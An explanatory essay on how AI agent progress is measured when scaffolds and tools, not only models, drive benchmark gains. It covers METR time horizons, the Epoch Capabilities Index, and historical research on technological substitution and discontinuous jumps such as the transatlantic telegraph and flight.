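# Measuring AI progress on tasks when scaffolds and tools, not only models, drive the gains

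## What is being measured: a model, a system or a task done?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps and uses a trained language model to choose each step. For example, a user can describe a bug to a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and the agent searches the code, edits files and runs tests until it has a fix. Several research groups chart how quickly such agents are improving, and forecasters extrapolate from the charts. The points on these charts are nearly always labeled with a model's name, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, although the model is only one part of the agent that was tested.

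The *model* is the trained network with its weights (the numbers set by training) fixed. It takes in text, split into units called tokens, and puts out more text. On its own, it cannot open a file or start a program. The *scaffold* is the software that turns a model into an agent by running its loop, tools, memory and prompts. Many writers call it a harness, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reports that the meanings of both words have blurred. A *tool* is a program or service that the model can call, such as a terminal, a search engine or a proof checker. A *system* combines one or more models, the scaffold, the tools and a run budget, which is the tokens, money or time the system may use on one task.

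### One repair, step by step

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a made-up test case in which an agent has to fix a login system that lets people in when the password field is empty. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex would run on a task like this.

The scaffold first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling each one, a note on the current folder and permissions, and the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. Here the reply would probably be a request to read the files that handle logins. The scaffold runs that command, adds the contents of the files to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The next reply might be an edit, which the scaffold applies, and the one after that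 a request to run the tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the prompt too, so the model's next output can take account of it. A single job may take hundreds of tool calls. The loop stops when a reply contains no tool call, only a message that the work is finished.

The prompt grows at every step, and each model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When the history passes a set length, Codex therefore replaces it with a shorter version. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model keeps no memory from one step to the next beyond what the scaffold puts back into the prompt. If the scaffold drops an error message, the model can't use it in later steps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists six jobs for the scaffold: presenting observations,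 assembling the prompt, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing files and notes, and checking results.

Grading happens outside the loop. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from twelve Python projects, gives a patch the same mark whether a system or a human programmer wrote it. The system receives the code as it stood before the repair and the text of the bug report (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). A grader then applies the system's patch and runs tests that the bug had caused to fail, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

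### Three levels of measurement

An evaluator can measure the model, the system or the job.

Pretraining loss is a measure of the model. It records how badly the network predicts text that it has not seen. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

so a model that gives high probability to each next token has a low loss. No scaffold or tool comes into it. Loss also falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation, as Guo and colleagues note, which makes it pleasant to forecast. It gives no direct answer on whether the login hole gets closed.

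An agent's benchmark score measures the model and its scaffold together. Zhang and colleagues write it as $B(M, H)$, a function of the model $M$ and the scaffold $H$. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of coding tasks, they list Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% in SEAL, a standard scaffold, and at 55.4% in Claude Code. Both figures are valid, because the model has no definite score until the scaffold is specified. Running every model in one scaffold gives something closer to a model-level metric, but the ranking may not hold in other scaffolds.

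The job itself needs a functional metric, such as verified repairs per dollar, that measures how well the work gets done, whatever technology does it. In an experiment reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), one small bug in the researchers' own code took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and an outside contractor 81 minutes. Maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to review a model's attempt at such a repair. Suppose that an engineer costs \$100 an hour, an attempt costs \$2 in model fees and half of the attempts pass review. Each accepted repair by the agent then costs about $(2 + 6)/0.5 = 16$ dollars, while the maintainer's repair costs \$8 and the contractor's \$135, excluding review. On these partly invented figures, a single metric places the agent ahead of the contractor and behind the maintainer.

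Either a cheaper model or a scaffold that wastes fewer attempts would move the agent along that axis, and the metric alone cannot separate the two effects. The metric also depends on how well the benchmark's tests check each patch. Brand and Denain warn that a patch can pass the tests and still introduce a new bug, so published scores may be too high.

### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, publishes the *time horizon*, probably the best-known measure of AI agents. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

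To get it, METR pays engineers to attempt software tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length $t$ of each task. The current suite has 228 tasks. For 29% of them the length rests on an expert's value, because usable timings were missing, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The AI system then makes several attempts at each task, and a scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the results:

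$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The fit gives each system its own $h$ and $\beta$. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Since $\sigma(x) = 0.8$ at $x = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the 80% horizon is $h\,e^{-1.39/\beta}$. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of roughly 0.8 to 1.

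An agent with a two-hour time horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each, as some people assume. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. People also misread the horizon as the time that an agent can work unattended.

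The scale is also less even than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. How much a jump on this chart means depends on where on the scale it occurs.

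Kwa and colleagues describe each system they test as "an AI model and a scaffold", and plot its time horizon against the model's release date. They ran most models in a basic scaffold that executes one command at a time. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools, so they ran it in Triframe, a scaffold in which the model writes a plan, proposes six commands and scores each one twice. Triframe then runs the one with the highest score. METR now chooses among several scaffolds for each new model after trials on a small practice set, and fixes failures that look spurious.

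That is a reasonable way to find out what each model can do. But it means that the famous line lies somewhere between a *fixed-scaffold series*, which would show successive models in the same scaffold, and a *best-system series*, which would show the best score that any available combination of model and scaffold had reached by each date.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks lose their usefulness, often within months, as new models approach full marks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The justification is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks.

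Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the present version. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of the model, $D_b$ the difficulty of the benchmark and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models near that point. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but moving from 140 to 150 on the index lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on the first and from 25% to 72% on the second.

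A statistical fit estimates every $C_m$, $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ together, using only the scores and no data on dates or computation. Epoch then sets an arbitrary scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. When the index came out, Epoch AI observed that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon.

This formula has no term for the scaffold, even though the scores come from many different scaffolds. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and METR's time horizons, and uses each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort. Ho and colleagues state that results from outside sources generally do not use the same scaffold for every model.

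Suppose a scaffold adds $s$ points of capability on some benchmark, so that the bracket becomes $C_m + s - D_b$. If every model on that benchmark uses the same scaffold and gets the same $s$, the fit absorbs it into $D_b$, so the benchmark looks easier and the models' capability estimates don't change. If newer models come with better scaffolds, $s$ grows over time, and a constant $D_b$ cannot absorb the growth. Part of the growth may show up as a poor fit where other benchmarks disagree. The rest is added to $C_m$ and credited to the model.

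Scores on question-and-answer tests, which need no agent loop, also depend on how the test is run, though to a lesser degree. Anthropic reported 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to evaluation settings.

### From scores to forecasts

Forecasters usually plot each model's value on a measure like these against its release date. They pick a scale on which the points lie near a straight line, fit the line and extend it. For time horizons that scale is logarithmic. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would take about six and a half more doublings. At 207 days each, that would take 3.7 years from o3's release, until the end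 of 2028. The paper's central estimate was mid-2029, because o3 lay above the fitted line.

The method has changed little since. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits lines to the logarithms of the 50% and 80% horizons, one starting in 2019 and another in 2023, and extends them to a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear of 2,000 hours. Resampling the models 10,000 times gives an uncertainty band around the date when a line reaches each of these lengths. The band reflects uncertainty about which models are in the sample, but not about METR's tasks. The fit also leaves out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Epoch AI uses a simpler line for its index, estimating that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. Its data table identifies every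 entry by model.

Other forecasts use training computation instead of the date. Ho and colleagues write capability as $C_m = k \log F_m + b$, where $F_m$ is the computation used in training. They interpret $b$ as the quality of the training algorithms and estimate from its growth that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. But a better scaffold raises scores at the same $F_m$, so it also raises $b$ and looks like an improvement in the training algorithms. They acknowledge that scores depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and the computation used at test time.

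So when a chart labels its points only with model names, part of the slope may come from software that someone can rewrite in an afternoon, without a training run. How should a forecast count those gains? Would a chart of completed work, such as verified repairs per dollar, show jumps that don't appear in a chart of models?

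## What has research on technological substitution found about measuring progress?

Technological substitution is the replacement of one technology by another that serves the same function, as when oil took over from coal, or lithium batteries from lead-acid ones. A data series that follows one device misses the progress that arrives with its successor, and people who chart substitution have long faced this problem, which is similar to the one with AI charts. Some of them measure the successor's market share, while others measure how well the job gets done. The two measures are easy to confuse because S-shaped curves appear in both kinds of research.

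### Market share

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed the standard model of market share. If $f$ is the new technology's share of the market, then

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \exp\big[2\alpha\,(t-t_0)\big],$$

where $t_0$ is the date at which the share reaches one half and $\alpha$ sets the speed. The left-hand side is the ratio of the new technology's sales to the old one's, and in the model this ratio grows by the same factor every year. The share itself then follows an S-curve, also known as a logistic curve, which starts slowly, is steepest at 50% and flattens out near 100%.

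Suppose a new technology has 10% of a market in year 0 and 50% in year 4. The ratio of its share to the old technology's share has risen ninefold, from 1/9 to 1. Under the model, the ratio rises ninefold again over the next four years, to 9, so the new technology's share in year 8 is 90%. (Here $2\alpha = \ln 9 / 4 \approx 0.55$ per year.) Two observations therefore determine the whole curve, including its future, which is probably a good part of the model's appeal. Fisher and Pry found that it fitted existing data on a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well.

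Energy markets usually have more than two competitors, and logistic curves for all of them will not in general add up to 100%. Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, solved this by giving the oldest source that was still growing whatever share the others left over. They applied the method to about 300 cases, from the world's energy supply down to single countries and electric utilities. For the world as a whole, a new source needed about 100 years to go from 1% to 50%, and no source got past 60% to 70% before losing share to newer ones. They tested the method by fitting the curves only to data from 1900 to 1920 and extrapolating. The error was about 7% after half a century that included a depression and a war.

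That is impressive, but it depended on knowing which technologies were competing. The model cannot forecast the appearance of a new technology. Marchetti and colleagues added nuclear power by hand, using plants then under construction or planned, and gave a source called "solar or fusion" a purely hypothetical start in 2000. They also had little evidence for choosing the logistic curve over similar curves. In the preface to Peterka's *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, the group writes that the data are too coarse to tell such curves apart and that they keep the logistic because it is simple.

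The bigger limitation for measuring progress is that market share can keep rising when performance isn't improving. Peterka's theory traces shifts in share to differences in profit, because higher profits can fund faster growth. Suppose a new kind of power plant is a fifth cheaper to run than the old kind, and neither kind ever improves. Owners of the new plants earn more and build more of them, so the ratio of new to old keeps rising. The new plants can take over the market along a clean S-curve that lasts decades.

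Performance can also improve for years with little effect on market share. *Technological Shift* (Robinson, 1979) added learning curves to a model of two competing products, so each product gets cheaper as its makers gain experience. In the model, a new product that starts at ten times the old product's cost makes heavy losses and attracts no investment, however fast it could have improved. Such a product needs a niche where buyers will pay more. Plastics began as substitutes for whalebone and tortoiseshell, and only later competed with glass and wood.

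The S-curve misleads forecasters when they apply it to performance rather than share. A share has to flatten because it can't exceed 100%, but performance has no such ceiling, or at least none that anyone can identify from the early data. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, reports that a logistic curve fitted to the original data behind Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two, has a ceiling below $10^4$ components. By 2008 the industry had reached about $10^9$, at least 100,000 times the fitted ceiling.

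An AI benchmark score, such as the percentage of bugs repaired, measures performance, but like a market share, it cannot exceed 100%. The score will therefore follow something like an S-curve even if the systems keep improving at a steady rate, flattening near the top because the test runs out of hard problems.

### Performance at a function

Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, classify technologies by function rather than by device. A function is defined by what a technology acts on (matter, energy or information) and what it does to it, such as storing, transporting or transforming it. A battery stores energy, a telephone cable transports information and a gas turbine transforms energy. For each function, they choose metrics that can compare any devices that perform it, however those devices work. Most of these metrics measure trade-offs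 by dividing something users want by something they want to use less of. For energy storage, the metrics are watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per dollar.

Koh and Magee collected records from journals, old engineering books, government reports and industry yearbooks, covering more than 100 years where they could. They kept the highest value in each period and fitted an exponential curve to those points. They had done the same for information technology in an earlier paper. The table gives some of the growth rates they report.

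| Function | Information: gain per year | Energy: gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Store | information stored per unit cost, 26% | energy per kilogram, 2.8%; energy per dollar, 3.1% |
| Transport | bandwidth, 19% | power times distance, 13%; the same per dollar, 4.3% |
| Transform | calculations per second, 37%; the same per unit cost, 31% | power per litre, 4.6%; power per dollar, 6.4% |

At 2.8% a year a quantity doubles in about 25 years, and at 37% in about two.

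Many of these series stay on the same trend when one technology replaces another. The best batteries went from lead-acid to lithium-polymer between the 1880s and 2005, and energy per kilogram stayed close to one exponential curve. Gas turbines, developed in the 1930s and 1940s, later overtook piston engines in power per litre. High-voltage direct current was replacing alternating current on power lines, again with no visible break in the trend. Alternating current showed signs of levelling off during the change, so a chart of alternating current alone would have suggested that progress was ending.

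Koh and Magee describe the improvement they found as continual, "if not continuous". The qualification matters because the arrival of electric power transmission at least changed the slope of its series and may have produced a modest jump. In 1890 electric lines could already carry about 100 times as much power times distance as ropes, belts and shafts. Data from the first years are missing, so we don't know how suddenly that lead appeared. By 2005 the gap had widened to about eight orders of magnitude, because the electric series grew 13% a year and the mechanical one 0.7%.

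Whether a substitution shows up can also depend on the metric. By 2005, lithium batteries had far overtaken lead-acid ones per kilogram, but not per dollar. Engine power per dollar barely improved in the last 60 years of the data. Koh and Magee suspect that this apparent stagnation comes from the metric, because engine makers were spending money on fuel efficiency, quieter running and cleaner exhaust, none of which counts as power.

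Koh and Magee argue that progress is exponential across devices because engineers build on everything already known. If a capability $Q$ improves at a rate proportional to its present level, then $dQ/dt = kQ$, so $Q = Q_0 e^{kt}$. This assumes that the new device draws on the same stock of knowledge as the old one. In a footnote, they say that one might otherwise expect breaks in the rate of progress.

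Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, put the rate $k$ at 3% to 65% a year depending on the field, and attribute much of the variation to how strongly the parts of a product interact. An engineer who changes one part of an engine often has to change others, for instance to deal with heat or weight. Parts of a computer chip are easier to improve separately.

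Magee counts more than 40 long series with roughly exponential growth, and Moore's law is the only one that anyone had predicted. The smooth trends in batteries and power lines therefore don't seem to come from people aiming for them, as the chip industry did when it planned around Moore's law. That explanation is harder to rule out for AI, where developers know the trend lines well.

### Steps and waits

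Research in marketing finds much less smooth progress. A popular management theory holds that each technology's performance follows its own S-curve. Progress is slow while engineers master the basics, speeds up as money and people arrive, and levels off near some limit. On the simplest reading, a new technology starts out performing worse than the old one, and their curves cross only once.

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve theory in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), using 14 technologies in four markets. They found that performance stayed flat for long periods between jumps. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed, which a single S-curve does not predict. Their earlier working paper, *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004), covered 23 technologies.

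Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned the finding into a forecasting model. They used 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries. In each market they picked the attribute that mattered most to buyers, such as dots per square inch for printers. For each technology and year they recorded the best value among products on sale. They classed a year as flat if no better product appeared, and counted any improvement, however small, as a step.

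The Step And Wait model treats the size of a technology's next step and the wait before it as random quantities, whose averages depend on the technology's history and on circumstances such as the number of competitors. Its developers tested it by setting aside the last five years of each series and predicting them from the rest. It did better than an exponential curve or the usual S-curves. Technologies with long average waits tended to have large steps. With more competitors, steps were smaller and waits longer, perhaps because money and researchers were spread over more projects. Moore's law did not hold for all the technologies, even within a single market.

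### Why the two pictures differ

Both studies measure batteries in watt-hours per kilogram. At least for batteries, then, whether progress looks like a smooth exponential or a staircase depends on how the researchers build the series, not on the unit.

Koh and Magee draw a single best-available line through the best battery of each period, whatever its chemistry, while Sood and colleagues draw a separate line for each technology. When lead-acid batteries stop improving, the lead-acid line stays flat, but the best-available line continues with the next chemistry. When several rival technologies improve at different times, the best-available line includes gains from all of them, so it will often have shorter flat stretches than any single technology's line.

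The spacing of the data also affects whether progress looks smooth or stepped. If a battery maker sells products rated at 100 in year 0, 130 in year 5 and 170 in year 10, a yearly record of the best product on sale shows eight flat years and two jumps of about 30%. The three launches alone fit a nearly perfect exponential, with growth of about 5% a year. Any record of the best result so far looks like a staircase when sampled often enough, and Sood and colleagues' definition of a flat year ensures that they sample often enough to see the steps.

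A century-long chart on a logarithmic scale has the opposite weakness, because even quite large jumps can be hard to see on it. Power times distance rose by a factor of millions between 1889 and 2005. A sudden tenfold jump would take up less than a sixth of the chart's height, yet at 13% a year it equals roughly 18 years of progress. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed historical jumps, measures them in these years of progress. $R^2$, the share of variation that the fitted line accounts for, doesn't help much either. An otherwise perfect exponential over that range, with one such jump in the middle, would still have an $R^2$ of about 0.98, and the actual series has 0.93. Koh and Magee's high $R^2$ values are therefore good evidence against saturation but much weaker evidence against jumps.

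How broadly the function is defined also matters. A series for "transporting information" can draw on many devices, including the telegraph and the internet, while one for "screen resolution" covers a few kinds of monitor and only one of the things buyers want from them. Sood and colleagues point out that makers of older cathode-ray monitors competed mainly on resolution until flat screens arrived and compactness became a selling point. Effort can then move to the new feature, and the resolution line flattens even though monitors are getting better. A trade-off metric reduces this problem when the new feature is one of its inputs, as volume is in watt-hours per litre, but doesn't eliminate it, as the engine example showed.

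The two pictures are compatible. A function can improve at a fairly steady rate over a century even though each technology that serves it improves in steps and the function itself has jumps large enough to disrupt a five-year plan. Which picture a forecaster should use depends mostly on how far ahead they need to forecast. Koh and Magee say their approach is not meant for short-term projections or for projections about particular devices.

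### Substitutes and complements

Two goods are substitutes if making one cheaper reduces demand for the other, as with lead-acid and lithium batteries. They are complements if it increases demand for the other, as with cars and paved roads. Robinson mentions that the spread of roads made cars more useful. She ends her paper by warning that models like hers include only competition. She argues that technologies that support each other and develop together are probably just as important, and that improving each part of a system doesn't guarantee a better whole.

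A scaffold is usually a complement to a model. It does nothing without one, and a better scaffold makes the model more valuable. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Pro in Claude Code than in a standard scaffold, but Claude Code did not replace any of the model's work. A Fisher–Pry curve comparing models with scaffolds would be meaningless, since every agent contains both. The curve could sensibly describe agents replacing contractors on small repairs, or one scaffold replacing another.

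A scaffold can replace a model only indirectly, by letting a cheaper model do the same job as a more expensive one. In a hypothetical example, an expensive model in a plain scaffold costs \$2 per attempt and produces an acceptable repair 60% of the time, while a cheap model in a better scaffold costs \$0.50 and succeeds 50% of the time. In model fees alone, an accepted repair costs \$3.33 from the first system and \$1.00 from the second, a saving of 70%. But somebody has to review each attempt. If a review costs \$6, the totals are $(2+6)/0.6 = 13.33$ dollars and $(0.5+6)/0.5 = 13$ dollars, and the saving shrinks to 2.5%. A metric such as accepted repairs per dollar therefore needs as much care in deciding which costs to include as in deciding which repairs to accept.

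Much of Koh and Magee's procedure carries over to AI. One can define the job, choose a metric that applies to any system, including human workers, and build a best-system series by recording the best value at each date and the system that reached it. A fixed-scaffold series is closer to what Sood and colleagues plot, because it holds part of the technology constant, and it can level off when the scaffold limits the score. It makes sense to keep both, because if the best-system line rises while the fixed-scaffold line stays level, the gain probably came from the scaffold, the tools or a bigger run budget.

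Their finding of smooth progress applies less well to AI, though the short AI record is not the main reason. Magee observes that Moore could see a trend within four years because chips improved tenfold in three and a half, whereas a battery engineer would have needed a career of about 40 years to see as much change. Judged by the amount of improvement it covers, the AI record is already long. METR's time horizon grew more than a thousandfold between 2019 and early 2025, while energy per kilogram in batteries grew about thirtyfold in 120 years.

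The assumption of a shared stock of knowledge is the weaker point. The developers of lithium batteries drew on much of what was known from earlier batteries, but a tool can give an AI system something that the model's developers never had to build. For instance, a scaffold that connects a model to a proof checker gives it the results of decades of work on formal logic in one step. The record of batteries and power lines does not rule out a jump in performance when that happens.

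## Why can progress on a task jump when each technology improves smoothly?

The battery and power-line series that Koh and Magee collected stayed near their trends when one device replaced another, but some other series jumped. The record speed for crossing the Atlantic rose slowly for centuries, then roughly quadrupled with one flight in June 1919, although aircraft had been getting faster at a fairly even pace since 1903. AI Impacts has studied dozens of trends for jumps like this.

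### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the formula for turning a jump, or discontinuity, into years of earlier progress. If a series stands at $y_0$ in year $t_0$ and at $y_1$ in year $t_1$, and had been rising by $r$ units a year, the size is

$$D = \frac{y_1-y_0}{r} - (t_1-t_0).$$

Suppose a series was at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new device now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a series that grows exponentially at a rate $g$ a year, the first term becomes $\ln(y_1/y_0)/\ln(1+g)$. Because the formula subtracts the time that has passed, a century's worth of progress that comes after a century of standstill doesn't count as a jump.

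When earlier progress was slow, a given gain equals more years of it. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, so the first nuclear weapons, at around 4,500 times its strength, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend. In a fast field, few gains are large enough to equal many years of progress. METR's time horizon doubles every 207 days, so it would have to rise about 200,000-fold at once to count as a ten-year jump.

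AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends and lists 88 jumps of ten years or more, from 63 events. Many of these jumps are unsurprising because the trends are short or noisy. For example, in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*, Columbus's second voyage counts as a 1,465-year jump over his first, partly because he reached America by accident on the first. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century, and Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) describes each one.

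| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
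| Paris Gun, 1918 | greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

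This list is not a reliable guide to how often jumps occur, as AI Impacts warns. Its researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched for pictures of abrupt graphs. From about ninety suggestions, they favoured trends that looked likely to contain a jump and had usable data. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress, and the group treats that share as, at best, an upper bound for technology in general.

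### Crossing the Atlantic

Until 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship, which took about nine days at record speed. Telegraphs already worked on land, but nobody had laid a working cable across the ocean. A cable laid in 1858 carried messages for a few weeks before it failed, and it took 16 hours to send 98 words, or about six words an hour.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures progress using a 140-character message, a length its researchers chose "somewhat arbitrarily". At six words an hour, the telegraph cable took around four hours to send such a message, which was a jump of 2,085 years of progress. But a 1,400-word message would have taken more than nine days, and Grace points out that a ship was still faster for anything longer. Whether the cable counts as a jump therefore depends on the length of the message.

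The next working cable, in 1866, made another jump, this one of 1,335 years. That figure depends partly on AI Impacts' method, which starts a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row. AI Impacts therefore presumably compared the 1866 cable with a trend set mostly by ships.

Aircraft show more clearly what happened before the jump. From 1841 to 1909, the passenger speed record for crossing the Atlantic belonged to steamships competing for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, and it rose mostly in small steps. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the shortest non-stop crossing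 is about 1,600 miles.

Over the next sixteen years aircraft gained both speed and range. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds no jump before 1956 equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The gains in speed and range did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, which added all the speed aircraft had gained since 1903 to the record at once.

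Steam made Atlantic crossing speeds improve faster, but without an initial jump. The first ship to cross under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, according to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), so it cannot have raised the speed record. Crossing speed took roughly 300 years to double under sail and about 50 under steam.

Missiles are the extreme case, because their range depends almost entirely on their speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must gain enough speed at the start to cover the whole distance. Ignoring air and the curve of the Earth, the greatest range at launch speed $v$ is $v^2/g$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. A range of 1,600 miles then needs about 5 kilometres per second, of which the horizontal part is about 7,000 knots. The Lockheed Constellation, an aeroplane, had set a record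 of 288 knots in 1945. The Soviet R-7 of 1957 probably travelled at around 10,000 knots, but any missile able to make the crossing would have produced a very large jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that the jump would have amounted to less than a century of earlier progress only if the missile had flown at less than 2,314 knots, which is too slow to make the crossing.

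### The entry threshold

Flight and missiles have the same structure. Let $P_i(t)$ be the performance of technology $i$ and $q_i(t)$ its level on some other quality that the job requires, with a minimum of $q^*$. The record is the best performance among the technologies that qualify:

$$R(t) = \max\{\,P_i(t) : q_i(t) \ge q^*\,\}.$$

For crossing the Atlantic, $P$ is speed, $q$ is range and $q^*$ is about 1,600 miles. $R$ can jump even if every $P_i$ and $q_i$ rises smoothly, because a technology qualifies only once its $q_i$ reaches $q^*$.

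Suppose an incumbent technology starts at 100 and improves by 5% a year, while a challenger starts at 60 and improves by 30% a year but doesn't qualify for the task until year 5.

| Year | Incumbent | Challenger | Record with the threshold | Record without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 78 | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | 110 | 101 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 116 | 132 | 116 | 132 |
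| 4 | 122 | 171 | 122 | 171 |
| 5 | 128 | 223 | 223 | 223 |
| 6 | 134 | 290 | 290 | 290 |

In year 5 the record goes from the incumbent's 128 to the challenger's 223. At 5% a year the incumbent would have needed $\ln(223/128)/\ln 1.05 \approx 11$ more years to get there. Without the threshold, the challenger overtakes at

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(100/60)}{\ln(1.30/1.05)} \approx 2.4 \text{ years},$$

and at that moment the two are equal, so the record merely bends from 5% growth to 30%.

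More generally, if the incumbent grows at rate $a$ and the challenger at rate $b$, and the challenger qualifies at time $T$ after the lines have crossed, the jump is

$$D = (T-t^*)\,\frac{\ln\big((1+b)/(1+a)\big)}{\ln(1+a)}$$

years of the incumbent's progress. In the example the fraction is about 4.4, so each year that the challenger spends shut out after the crossing adds 4.4 years to the jump. If it qualifies before $t^*$, as steam did, there is only a bend. A slower incumbent makes the same event look far bigger. At 1% growth instead of 5%, the challenger's entry in year 5 would count as a jump of about 75 years, which goes some way to explaining why ships, with their centuries of slow improvement, are so easy to beat by hundreds of years.

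Missing data can produce the same pattern. Suppose there is no threshold, but the records for years 3 and 4 are lost. The series then goes from 110 in year 2 to 223 in year 5, which AI Impacts' formula again counts as a jump of about 11 years. The group knows about this problem and searched hardest for data from just before each apparent jump.

The derivation also implies that the record should grow faster after the jump than before, because the challenger now sets it. This fits Grace's finding that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect fast progress to continue rather than return to the old rate.

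Some of these jumps are also predictable. Grace argues that anyone watching rockets in the 1950s could have seen that their speed was rising faster than that of aircraft, and worked out that the speed of weapons delivery would jump when rockets reached intercontinental range. The jump could not have been predicted from the record of Atlantic crossing speeds alone. Predicting it required tracking both the speed and the range of rockets before they could cross the ocean.

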